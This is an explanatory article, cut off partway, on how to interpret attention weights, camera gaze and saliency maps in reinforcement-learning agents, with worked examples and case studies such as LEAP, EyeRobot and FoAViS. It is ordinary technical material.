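# Inspecting attention and gaze in learned agents for what they track

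## What attention, gaze and tracking mean in a learned agent

A learned agent is a computer program that observes an environment, chooses actions, and learns how to choose them through training. Such agents come to treat some parts of their input differently from others. A game-playing network may put most of its numerical weight on the patch of screen around an enemy, and a robot may turn its camera toward a door before driving through it. Attending to the enemy, using its position, and keeping track of it are separate facts about an agent, and one can be true while the next is false. But people who build or audit these systems treat the first as evidence of the second, and the second as evidence of the third.

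### Policies, partial observability and memory

The agents discussed here are trained by reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the parameters of a neural network to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The resulting function, called the policy, maps what the agent observes and remembers to its next action. For example, an agent that moves a paddle to catch balls might earn 1 per catch and nothing for looking at the ball or remembering it. If the trained agent does either, the habit helped it catch balls or developed alongside something that did.

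An environment is partially observable when the current observation leaves out information the agent needs. In a card game with a face-down discard pile, for example, a player who remembers the discards has an advantage. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the example of a robot in an office building where many corridor junctions look alike. A policy that used only the latest observation would do the same thing at every junction that looked the same. In general, a policy is therefore defined as a function of the whole history of observations and past actions, as in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022).

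Histories grow with every step, so a practical agent needs a running summary. The ideal one is a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the world might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four squares in which square 3 is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into the end wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with equal belief in squares 1, 2 and 4, or (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). After it moves east, but before it looks, the probabilities are (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300). It does not see the goal, which rules out square 3, and rescaling the rest gives (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After another move east and another failure to see the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent can now tell that it is probably in square 4, although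 every square it has seen looked the same.

A typical neural network agent has to learn its own memory rather than being given this calculation. In a recurrent network, the memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. At each step, the network computes a new hidden state from the old one, the last action and the new observation, hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the action then depends on hₜ. Other designs store past observations and read back from them. Whatever a recurrent agent retains about things out of view has to be somewhere in h, but the numbers are unlabeled, so an observer can't tell by looking at them whether they include the position of a ball.

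### Three signals called "attention"

The word covers weights inside a network, the pointing of a sensor, and maps that an analyst computes afterwards.

Attention weights are numbers that the network calculates each time it processes an input. The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer architecture. Each position in the input (a word, or a patch of an image) has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The network also produces a query q, of the same length d as the keys. It scores each position by how well key and query match, turns the scores into weights, and mixes the values in those proportions:

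sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

The middle line is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. The example below uses invented numbers for three positions in the ball-catching game. In it, d = 4, the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and each value is a single number for brevity.

| Position | Key | q · k | Score s | exp(s) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
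|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Wall | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Clock | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 10 | 0.90 |

The output is 1.57. An attention map of this step would show a bright spot on the ball, which has two thirds of the weight. But the clock contributes more to the output than the ball does, because its value is ten times as large, and the wall contributes nothing. A weight is only the proportion of a value in the mixture, and doesn't measure how large the value is or what later layers do with the result. Because the weights have to sum to one, some position gets a share even on a frame where nothing matters.

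Brightness also depends on small design choices, such as whether the scores are divided by √d. Vaswani and colleagues divide them because large scores push the softmax into a range where training barely changes it. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an Atari-playing agent whose attention omits this division. Without it, the same three keys would get weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the ball would look much more like the sole object of interest.

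The agent of Mott and colleagues divides the game screen into a grid and has four attention heads, each of which computes a query from the agent's memory of the previous step and produces a map of weights over the grid. Before the agent applies these weights, it passes the frame through layers that blend neighbouring pixels and carry over information from earlier frames. So a weight on the grid cell over the ball is a weight on whatever information those layers put there. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) raises the same problem for text, where the network's state at one word already contains information from the rest of the sentence.

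Gaze, in contrast, is an action. The agent controls where a sensor is or where it points, for example by setting a motor angle on a robot or the heading of a simulated camera. Attention weights combine information that has already arrived, whereas gaze determines which information arrives. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that their framework does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since nearly every action does some of both. Turning a camera takes time, for example, and driving forward reveals what is round the corner. A policy can therefore learn to point a camera as it learns any other action. Some designs share features of both attention and gaze. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a foveal module that concentrates on one region of the image without moving the camera. The region surrounds a fixation point that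 the agent predicts from the previous frame.

A saliency map comes from the analyst. The agent never computes it and has no access to it. In one common method, the analyst blurs or covers one patch of the input at a time, reruns the trained policy, and colours each patch by how much the policy's output changed. The map's appearance depends partly on the patch size, what replaces the patch, and which output the analyst measures.

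The literature uses terms like "attention" loosely. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures an agent's "attention" by aggregating saliency maps, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats saliency maps as showing where an attention-based agent focuses. But camera direction, attention weights and saliency maps measure different things, so they can disagree on a single frame without any of them being wrong. For example, the camera may point at the far end of a wall while the largest attention weight falls on the clock and the saliency map highlights the paddle.

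### Tracking a ball behind a wall

A ball rolls behind a wall. A child who is following it looks to the far end and waits. Psychologists call the underlying ability object permanence. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) gives a behavioural test, by which an agent has object permanence if it behaves as though objects continue to exist when it can't perceive them.

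Behaviour alone can mislead here, and the same paper includes synthetic "fraudster" agents built to look as if they had the ability. It is easy to see how one might arise without anybody building it. If every ball in training rolls left to right at one speed, a policy of going to the right-hand end whenever the ball vanishes will catch them all. Such an agent holds no information about where the ball is. A definition of tracking has to reach inside:

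*An agent tracks a variable X over an interval if its internal state carries information about X throughout that interval, and altering that information changes the agent's behaviour.*

"Carries information" means that, over many runs, different ball positions go with different internal states. This statistical condition is weak. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what several sciences mean by "representation", points out that a heart rate represents excitement in this sense. The second half of the definition is stricter. Suppose an experimenter changed the agent's memory from "ball near the left end" to "ball near the right end" and left everything else alone. If the agent was tracking the ball, the paddle should go right. If the paddle only jitters, the change may have broken something.

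Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out similar conditions for language models. A component should carry information about a property, the system should use that information for its task, and the component should be able to misrepresent the property. The possibility of error is also useful in the ball example. If the ball stops halfway, out of sight, an agent that tracks it by extrapolating from its speed will still go to the exit and wait, because its behaviour follows its record of the ball and that record is now false. The fraudster would wait there too, so the mistake alone doesn't distinguish them. Changing the ball's speed before it disappears would distinguish them, provided the speed affects when the paddle has to move.

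Changing an agent's record of something it tracks does not always change its behaviour. Baker and colleagues note that working memory can hold information that never becomes actionable and leaves no outward sign. If the game ends while the ball is still behind the wall, for example, changing the agent's record of the ball's position will not affect what the agent does. A null result is therefore evidence against tracking only if the ball's position would have mattered to a choice the agent had to make.

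### What an inspector may claim

Somebody who has looked at an attention map or a camera trace may want to conclude any of the following:

- information from X reached the network (the input claim);
- X affected the action (the use claim);
- the agent tracks X (the tracking claim).

The input claim can be true even when the use claim is false. The clock's pixels enter the network with every frame, and in the table above its value dominates one intermediate result. Later layers may still cancel that contribution, so that the paddle moves the same way whatever the clock shows. A probe, a small model trained to read a variable out of internal activations, might still recover the time from such a network. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) labels this kind of finding "present-only", meaning that the information is recoverable but the evidence doesn't support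 its causal use.

An agent can use an object's position without tracking the object. For example, a policy with no memory might move the paddle toward whatever column the ball occupies in the current frame. Covering the ball changes the action, which is strong evidence that the policy uses the ball's position. But when the ball goes behind the wall, the paddle stops, because the policy reads the position from each frame and doesn't remember it.

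An agent can also track X while attending elsewhere, which is harder to see from a map. In a game with two balls, one may be hidden behind a wall while the camera and most of the attention weight are on the other. The hidden state may still hold the missing ball's position and speed, and the paddle may reach the exit in time. The missing ball has no pixels on those frames, so the map has nowhere to show attention to it. *Towards mental time travel* (2021) uses a task that forces this separation between tracking and attention. Objects jump out of their boxes three times each, the lids close after delays of up to 30 seconds, and the agent is then told to look backward and gets a small reward for obeying. Once it has turned round, it has to rely on memory for anything that depends on which object is where.

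An agent can also learn from something's absence, which leaves it nothing to attend to. The agent in the corridor became more confident that it was in square 4 because the goal did not appear. Mott and colleagues make a related criticism of saliency maps, which cannot reveal decisions that depend on something absent from the frame. Showing that an agent tracks something therefore doesn't guarantee that the other claims hold on the same frame. An agent can track the ball while receiving no information from it at that moment. Inspectors therefore can't infer from a bright spot that the agent has memory, or from a dark spot that it lacks memory.

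### Faithful and plausible explanations

Attention maps persuade people partly because they show what a person would have looked at. Being persuaded for this reason conflates two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. "The agent went left because it saw the ball go left" is highly plausible, but the explanation is unfaithful if the policy actually responded to the ball's shadow. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If a policy reads the time off a corner of the scoreboard, an accurate account of it may strike everyone as absurd.

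The fact that an explanation helps people doesn't prove that it is faithful to the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted content words signal a correct answer, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

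Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness. Tutek and Šnajder also want explanations to reflect the model's true reasoning, but they measure this by whether attention falls on the words a human reader would judge relevant. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that measures plausibility. Their standard is better for agents, since a policy trained only on reward is under no pressure to rely on the things a person would. A test of faithfulness must be one the explanation could fail, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also requires. For example, the claim "it attends to the ball" passes if the agent's action changes with the ball and fails otherwise, however natural the attention map looks.

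Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so anyone who looks for a counterexample will usually find one. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A map might explain the paddle's movements well while the ball is in the open, but poorly once the ball goes behind the wall.

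## How task reward teaches an agent where to look

An agent rewarded only for reaching a goal gets no direct reward for where it points its camera. It can still learn where to look, because what it sees affects its next actions, and those actions affect whether it reaches the goal. Training should therefore favour glances that help with the task, and the others should become rarer. This is the best reason to treat gaze as evidence of what an agent uses, but its strength depends on the reward and the training setup.

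### The value of a glance

Gökbakan, Caron and Souères (2026), in *LEAP*, define the value of a gaze as the improvement in expected return that it makes possible. They call this the value of information, a term they credit to Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). If a glance produces some result z, and the agent then picks the best action a, the definition is:

value of information = E_z[ maxₐ E(return | a, z) ] − maxₐ E(return | a)

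The first term is the reward the agent can expect if it sees z before choosing, and the second is the reward it can expect if it chooses without looking. A glance is worth taking when the difference is larger than the reward the agent gives up by looking.

Suppose a reward of 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the agent may open only one. Without looking, it can expect 0.5. A glance subtracts 0.1 from the reward and indicates the right door 90% of the time. An agent that glances and then opens the indicated door can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The information adds 0.4 to the expected reward, for a net gain of 0.3. But if the agent already knows which door is right, it gets 1 without the glance and 0.9 with it. The table shows what happens between these two cases.

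| Belief in the favoured door | Return without a glance | Return with a glance, before cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

If the agent believes with probability 0.95 that one door is right, a glance has no value even if it carries no penalty. When the glance indicates the other door, the probability that that door is right rises only to 0.32, so the agent should still open the door it favoured.

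An agent may ignore an object because the object makes no difference to the task, or because the agent already knows all it needs to know about it. Either reason could explain why a camera never turns toward a door. The value of a glance also depends on timing, since looking at the doors after opening one of them is useless.

### How training reaches a camera

Training does not calculate the value of a glance. The usual method, called a policy gradient, finds out by trial and error. The policy chooses its actions with some randomness, and these include its camera movements. After an episode, training compares the return G with a baseline b, which is roughly the return it expected, and shifts the policy's parameters in the direction

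(G − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | historyₜ)

where π(aₜ | historyₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. A return above the baseline makes every action in the episode more likely, and a return below it makes them all less likely.

For example, suppose an agent in the two-door game glances in half its episodes and, when it does, always opens the door the glance indicates. Its average return is 0.65. A correct glance leads to a return of 0.9, which is 0.25 above average, and a misleading one leads to −0.1, which is 0.75 below. Since nine glances in ten are correct, episodes with a glance return 0.15 more than average overall and episodes without one return 0.15 less, so the agent learns to glance more often.

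This works because the agent already acts on what it sees. An untrained agent doesn't. Let q be the probability that it glances, and u the probability that it then goes by what it saw instead of opening a door at random. The expected return is

J = 0.5 + q(0.4u − 0.1)

When u is 0, a glance only reduces reward by 0.1, so training makes glances rarer. Glances increase reward overall once u passes 0.25. But the slope that increases u is 0.4q, which shrinks as glances become rare, so an agent that gives up glancing early may never learn to use what a glance shows.

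Gökbakan and colleagues describe a similar trap for real cameras: "Moving the sensor hurts before it helps." An image-processing network trained on level, forward views learns to handle only those. When the camera tilts toward the ground, the new image may show a pit that the agent needs to know about, but the network processes the unfamiliar view poorly. The agent then does worse, and training discourages the tilt.

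Agents can escape this trap. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) trained small humanoid robots to play one-against-one football from 40 × 30 pixel images. The robots processed the images with a learned network and aimed the camera with their heads, and they still developed useful head movements. Gökbakan and colleagues therefore explain how learning to look can fail, and an agent that keeps its camera still may have fallen into this trap even though moving it would have helped.

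Attention weights inside a network are easier to train. In reinforcement learning the signal about which action was good still comes from trial and error, but from there backpropagation can carry it to each weight by exact calculation. For the softmax attention formula, the effect of a small change in one position's score is

∂output / ∂sᵢ = wᵢ(vᵢ − output)

In the earlier example with a ball, a wall and a clock, these slopes are −0.38, −0.38 and +0.76. If a larger output would have been better, a single frame is therefore enough to determine that training should raise the clock's score and lower the others. This doesn't work for a camera, because the agent has no image from the directions where it didn't look.

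Researchers have used two methods to train artificial vision systems to choose where to look. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, credit *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih and colleagues, 2014) with the first systematic deep-learning framework for viewing an image through a series of fixations. Its network took several crops of different sizes around a fixation point, combined them with a recurrent memory, and predicted coordinates for the next fixation. It then drew that fixation at random from a bell curve around those coordinates and learned by policy gradient, with a second network supplying the baseline. Other researchers made the cropping smooth so that backpropagation could adjust the coordinates directly. Hassler and colleagues report that the random version is easier to train and now more common.

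Their own experiments show another way training can go wrong. When they let the gaze-training signal also adjust the image-processing layers, performance on the main task fell substantially on three image datasets. Adding a term that kept the gaze choices more random reversed most of the drop. Their standard setup blocks the signal from reaching those layers, so the part of the network that selects fixations has to use features shaped only by the main task.

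### A robot with no reward for its camera

LEAP ("learned emergent active perception") is a clean test of whether task reward can teach an agent where to look. The agent must cross dangerous ground to reach a goal whose position it does not know. Its one depth camera has an 87° horizontal field of view and can turn up to 85° sideways and 60° up or down. The body can move only along its heading, so the agent can look away from its direction of travel only by turning the camera.

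Gökbakan and colleagues designed five types of terrain on which a level, forward view would not reveal the hazards:

- islands: platforms surrounded by moats, with narrow bridges across them;
- crests: a slope whose stages are joined by sunken bridges, visible only from close up;
- pillars: a dense field of pillars, in which some alleys are dead ends;
- bridges: two decks with two bridges between them, one of which has a hidden pit;
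- decoys: a central platform with the goal on one of two sides, and three short bridges to each side, only one of them clear.

The policy receives two overhead maps centred on the agent instead of the camera image, to avoid problems with unfamiliar views. The fine map is 3.2 metres across and the coarse map is 19.2 metres across. Fixed geometry converts each depth reading into a point on both maps. Each cell records the estimated height of the ground, the uncertainty of that estimate, how many camera rays have hit the cell, how many rays have hit the goal marker there, and whether the agent has visited. A patch of ground gets the same kind of entry whatever angle the camera views it from. The maps also serve as the agent's memory, and the evidence in a cell halves about every second on the fine map and about every seven seconds on the coarse map.

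The reward at each step of 0.1 seconds is

r = progress + success bonus − fall penalty − 0.002

Progress depends on φ, the cost of the lowest-cost safe route from the agent's position to the goal. At each step, the agent earns the decrease in φ divided by the cost of the whole route from the standard starting point. If the whole route costs 10, walking from φ = 8 to φ = 6 earns 0.2, and walking back loses 0.2. A detour to look at something and return therefore earns zero net progress and only takes time. The reward has no term for the camera's direction.

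Gökbakan and colleagues trained four kinds of agent, each with five random seeds. The first had a camera fixed straight ahead and level, and the second had one that swept side to side and up and down on a preset schedule. The third learned to control its camera. The fourth also controlled its camera but received the true maps of the terrain and the goal. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each kind of agent reached the goal. Each entry covers 2,000 episodes on layouts the agent had not seen in training.

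| Terrain | Fixed camera | Scripted sweep | Learned gaze | True maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 5.8 | 68.4 | 86.5 | 94.9 |
| Crests | 2.5 | 79.1 | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| Pillars | 97.7 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Bridges | 36.6 | 85.6 | 94.9 | 98.5 |
| Decoys | 29.9 | 62.6 | 89.5 | 95.3 |
| Mean | 34.5 | 74.2 | 92.7 | 97.3 |

The means kept the same order when the policies steered a four-legged robot in a physics simulator where it could trip and slip: 38% for the fixed camera, 79% for the sweep, 92% for learned gaze and 94% with true maps. Gökbakan and colleagues report no trials on a physical robot.

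### Fixed, scripted and fully informed controls

Anyone who wants to claim that an agent's camera movements serve its task should ask for the same comparisons.

Comparison with a fixed-camera agent shows whether a task requires learned gaze. The pillars terrain hardly does, because the obstacles stand at eye level and the camera turns with the body. The fixed-camera agent's success rate there is within about one point of the learned-gaze agent's. Someone who watched only the learned-gaze agent's camera turn from pillar to pillar might mistakenly conclude that the agent succeeded because of these glances. The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. In the physics simulator, the typical successful run on pillars took 54 seconds with a fixed camera and 33 with learned gaze, so looking around may save time even where it barely affects success.

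The scripted sweep shows whether the agent benefits from timing its glances or just from seeing more. Sweeping recovers much of what the fixed camera misses, so a good part of the benefit on most terrains comes from seeing more. The remaining 18.5 points on average require looking at the right moment, for example at a bridge while crossing it. On pillars, the sweep does worse than the fixed camera because it keeps turning the camera away from the obstacles ahead.

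The fully informed agent shows whether the camera moves to gather information. It has the same camera controls and can earn the same reward, but it can read the terrain from the true maps. In LEAP, its gaze drifts into a corner of the camera's range and stops there. If it had kept glancing around, the glances would have needed another explanation, such as a hidden reward for movement or leftover randomness from training. A steady gaze is not enough to show that an agent is attending to something, since this agent holds its camera still without needing the view.

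In a second example, Tirumala and colleagues compared camera-driven football robots with robots that received the true positions of the ball, the opponent and the goal. When the ball started behind them, the informed robots turned at 3.17 radians per second and the camera-driven ones at 2.78. The informed robots could turn straight to the ball, while the camera-driven ones had to search for it. Recordings of informed robots were also less useful for training camera-driven robots than recordings of camera-driven ones. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that this is because the informed robots didn't need to coordinate head and body to see.

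LEAP does not test a camera fixed at a downward tilt. The learned agent spends most of its time looking forward and down, and the fixed camera fails worst on islands and crests, where the crossings lie below a level gaze. A tilted camera might close part of the gap without moving. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the 58-point difference between learned and fixed gaze comes from a better angle and how much comes from choosing where to look.

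### What "from reward alone" leaves out

Gökbakan and colleagues write that gaze control emerges from the task reward alone. The claim is true in that no term of the reward refers to the camera, but it would be misleading to conclude that the agent needed nothing else.

The progress reward contains a lot of information about the terrain, because the program calculates φ from the true map. If the agent on the decoys terrain heads for a blocked bridge, the best safe route gets longer with each step, so the agent loses reward before its camera could have seen the pit. The agent never observes φ, but training gets a correction at every step based on where the pits are. A reward only for arrival would not have indicated which of several hundred steps was the mistake.

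The designers also helped the agent in other ways. Training began with starting points near the goal and moved them further away as the agent succeeded. With the map, the agent didn't have to learn to interpret unfamiliar views, and a dedicated channel marked the goal, so it didn't have to learn to recognise the goal either. The critic, a second part of the network used only during training to estimate future reward, received the true terrain and the goal's position. Gökbakan and colleagues say that training depends on the maps and on a suitable curriculum. All four of their agents had both, so the comparison doesn't measure how much either contributed.

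Robot football provides a different kind of evidence for the narrower claim. Tirumala and colleagues reused the reward from an earlier project in which the robots already knew where everything was, so nobody designed it to encourage looking. The robots still learned to pivot in search of the ball and to follow it with their heads. Their training also used a critic with access to the true positions, and the researchers widened the limits on the head joints to allow this behaviour.

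The word "emergent" can cover much more direct teaching. Luo, Tessler and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated humanoids to find, grasp and move objects in kitchens using only their own cameras and body sense. Their reward includes an optional term for looking:

look-at reward = 1 − √(1 − cos θ)

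Here θ is the angle between the agent's gaze and the direction of the target, which is the object before the grasp and a marker for its destination afterwards. The term is 1 when the agent looks straight at the target, about 0.63 at 30° off and 0 at 90°. Luo and colleagues report that searching to the left and right emerges when the object does not always start in view. The agent may well have discovered this search pattern itself, but the term rewards it for facing the object whether or not the view helps it grasp anything. Its gaze at a cup is therefore weak evidence that it uses what it sees of the cup.

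Designers add such terms as substitutes for the value of information, which they can't calculate while the agent is choosing where to look. These substitutes can conflict with the task. Gökbakan and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for coverage and keeps scanning places irrelevant to its route. They also cite a study of a flying robot in which a bonus for gathering information increased the area mapped but not how often the robot reached the goal. The reward function is therefore the first thing to check when interpreting an agent's gaze.

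### Eyes that learn from a hand

In robot manipulation, the reward for looking can depend on how well another learner predicts movements. In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) built EyeRobot, a robot arm with a separate camera that swivels like an eyeball. People first operated the arm by remote control while a 360° camera filmed the scene, so the researchers could later reconstruct what the eye would have seen in any direction. The hand learned to imitate the recorded movements using the eye's current view. The eye learned by reinforcement, and its reward was higher the closer the hand's predicted path came to the recorded path.

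The eye therefore receives more reward for views that help the hand predict correctly. In a task of dropping a towel into a bucket, it learned to search for the towel and then shift to the bucket as the arm progressed, without being shown where to look. Kerr and colleagues had first rewarded it for centring objects in its view, but long-range search still developed when they left out this pretraining, which is the important result for explaining where gaze comes from. Average success on the towel task was 62% without the pretraining and 72% with it, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 13 points on each figure.

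In the towel task, the robot also sometimes reached for a place it had not looked at. It looked left, saw no towel, and grasped at an average location on the right. Kerr and colleagues call this blind grasping and attribute it to the recordings, which contained few towels near the edges of the workspace. The glance affected the reach only through the absence of a towel. The hand's network receives just one frame at a time, along with the direction of the eye and the position of the arm, so a frame with no towel while the eye pointed left was enough to trigger the reach.

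The sensor partly determines how precisely an eye points at an object. EyeRobot's network sees the middle of each image in more detail than the edges, much as a human eye does. When Kerr and colleagues gave it uniform detail, the eye kept the target loosely in view but no longer centred it. It also divided its gaze between the target and a yellow cup that somebody moved nearby, and could lose the target entirely. An agent's gaze may therefore wander around an object because the agent can see it well enough from anywhere in the frame.

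Hari, Kerr and colleagues (2026) trained gaze in two stages in *EyeRobot 2.0*. First, a low-level policy learned to point two simulated eyes at a named object. Its reward was the negative distance between the point where the eyes converged and the object's position, which the researchers obtained from an object detector and a depth estimate. Next, a target selector learned which object to name at each stage of a task, with a reward for the hand's accuracy, as in the original EyeRobot. The system was therefore trained explicitly to look directly at objects, and only the order in which it looks at them comes from the task.

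Even that order is easy to misread, because the target selector receives the pose of the robot's arms and no image. When the gaze moves to the marker pen just before the hand picks it up, the selector has selected the pen based on the position of the arms, and it would presumably have done so from the same pose if someone had taken the pen away. The low-level policy does use the image to find the selected object, so "it looked at the pen because it saw the pen" is true only of that part of the system.

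Hari and colleagues also found that the eyes rested on a pencil pouch during parts of the marker task. The pouch always lay roughly straight ahead in the training recordings, and they describe it as a sort of anchor. The hand's network expresses positions relative to the point of gaze, and success in simulation fell by 21 points when they replaced these relative positions with fixed ones. A stationary object like the pouch may therefore be a convenient reference point for the hand, even at moments when it is otherwise irrelevant to the task.

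Gaze clearly helps this system, which succeeded in about 67% of physical trials, compared with 27% for a policy that received the same stereo images without gaze. Gaze determined which part of the image the network saw in detail and set the reference point for the hand. It did not reveal anything hidden, since both policies had the whole table in view.

### Fixations on still images

FoAViS, the "foveated active vision system" of Hassler and colleagues, uses no robot. The network views a photograph through four glimpses, each sharp at the centre and increasingly coarse toward the edges. The first is always at the middle of the image, and the network chooses where to place the rest. The reward for each choice is how much the next glimpse reduces the error on the task, which directly estimates how useful that glance was. The network gets no credit for a glance that helps only at a later step.

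Networks with the same architecture looked in different places when trained on different tasks. Those that classified photographs by their main object fixated mostly in a ring around the centre. Those that had to label every part of a scene spread their fixations more widely and tended to skip the top and bottom, where there is often only sky or ground. All of them avoided the very edge of the image, where much of the sharp region would have fallen outside the picture. This habit comes from the shape of the sensor, not the contents of the picture.

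The networks also avoided looking at the same place twice. The score for a location rose as a fixation there approached, dropped sharply after the network looked there, and partly recovered over later steps. Psychologists call this pattern in people inhibition of return, and builders of gaze models have often programmed it in by hand. No reward or penalty in FoAViS refers to it. The value of information predicts it, since a second look at a spot usually adds little to the first.

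Hassler and colleagues compared the networks' fixations with recordings of people looking at photographs. Both people and networks made more horizontal and vertical jumps than diagonal ones, except for the network that looked for digits in an artificial jumble. This suggests that the preference comes from how photographs are laid out. But people made shorter jumps than any of the networks. They also tended to follow a long jump with short ones nearby, which the networks did no more than random fixations would. The networks often reversed direction, as people do, but Hassler and colleagues think the edges of the image are the most likely cause. Human-like gaze makes an explanation more plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but does little to show that the network looks where it does for human-like reasons.

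In the same experiments, a network trained and tested with random fixations was right 63.7% of the time on the classification task. When Hassler and colleagues gave that network fixations chosen by one that had learned where to look, its accuracy rose to 66.3%. A network that used its own learned gaze throughout reached 68.5%. So about half of the 4.8-point gain comes from looking in better places, and the rest comes from the network adapting to the places it usually looks. On COCO-Stuff, one of the scene-labelling datasets, learned fixations gave the network trained with random fixations no advantage over a fixed triangle of locations.

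### From gaze statistics to particular objects

LEAP's comparisons show that gaze as a whole improves the agent's success, but not that the agent looks at pits, bridges or anything else in particular. The evidence about where it looks is a distribution of camera directions over 10,000 episodes, concentrated ahead and below the horizon. A camera at the same downward angle can point at a pit, a bridge or bare ground, depending on where the agent is standing.

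This distribution could be explained by the agent checking for pits or by the design of the map. The fine map loses half its evidence every second, so an agent that walks forward has to keep looking at the ground in front of it to have a usable map, whether or not a pit is nearby. To separate these explanations, one could record which object the camera's rays hit on each frame and compare that with a baseline, such as camera movements from a different episode replayed along the same path. If the agent seeks out pits, its real gaze should land on them more often than the replayed gaze does.

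Learned gaze can also be a habit that suited the training conditions. When Gökbakan and colleagues started the agent close to the goal, it ran out of time in 7.7% of episodes, compared with 0.3% from the usual distance, although it fell about equally often. It had learned to survey the terrain first and had rarely practised the steep upward look needed when a nearby goal marker floats high. The scripted sweep did better at these short distances. An inspector who interpreted the opening survey as a search for the goal would have expected the agent to find a goal almost overhead.

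Two agents with the same task can also look in different places. Hassler and colleagues compared the preferred next locations of networks that differed only in their random seed, given the same image and the same earlier fixations. From the second fixation onward, these locations were at least 20% of the image's width apart on average. This is less than the distance between networks trained for different tasks, but enough for one network to look at a dog's head and another at its tail. A finding that one trained agent looks at a certain object may therefore not hold for agents trained from other seeds, which may have solved the task differently.

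Tirumala and colleagues tested more directly whether gaze follows an object. They simulated the robot standing with a ball in front of it, rolled the ball at up to 1 metre per second in a random direction, and let the policy move only the head. Over 16 episodes they measured the angle between the centre of the camera's view and the ball. The head movements kept the ball in view, whereas a robot with a fixed head often lost it. The physical robot also followed balls of various colours and sizes, so the behaviour does not depend on one familiar ball. A policy that followed any moving object would also pass this test. Rolling a box past the robot would be a simple way to check whether this policy does.

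## Reading attention that is built into the policy as a bottleneck

A camera's direction shows which view reached an agent, but not what the policy did with it. Some designers put a second selection inside the policy, at a bottleneck that all information from the image must pass through to reach the action. Attention weights are easiest to interpret there, because a position with a weight of zero adds nothing to an attention head's output. If the rest of the policy receives the image only through that output, nothing at that position can affect the action by that route at that step.

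Attention elsewhere in a network gives no such guarantee, and even at a bottleneck the guarantee is limited. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so many positions with small weights could together make a meaningful contribution. The policy may also have other inputs, or remember what it received from the same position a moment earlier, when the weight was high.

### An Atari agent that queries the screen

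The Atari agent of Mott and colleagues has a bottleneck of this kind. At each step it works as follows:

1. Two convolutional layers and a recurrent layer turn the frame of 210 × 160 pixels into a grid of 27 × 20 cells, with 128 numbers in each cell.
2. Eight of these numbers serve as the cell's key and the other 120 as its value. The network appends the same 64 fixed numbers to both, to encode where the cell is.
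3. A small network reads the policy's memory from the previous step and produces four queries of 72 numbers, one for each attention head.
4. Each head applies its query to all 540 cells and returns the weighted sum of their values.
5. The four sums go to a second recurrent network, along with the queries, the previous action and the previous reward. This network chooses the action and estimates future reward.

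The grid contains 64,800 value numbers, and the four sums contain 736. The agent played well despite this compression. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player, its median score over 57 games was 407%, compared with 285% for a standard network without the bottleneck and 45% for a recurrent version of that network.

The 64 location numbers are necessary because a sum comes out the same in any order. Without them, the policy could learn that there is a ghost on the screen but would have trouble learning where. They are products of waves that run down and across the grid, such as

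S = cos(πui/h) cos(πvj/w)

where i and j are the cell's row and column, h and w are the height and width of the grid, and u and v set how quickly the waves repeat.

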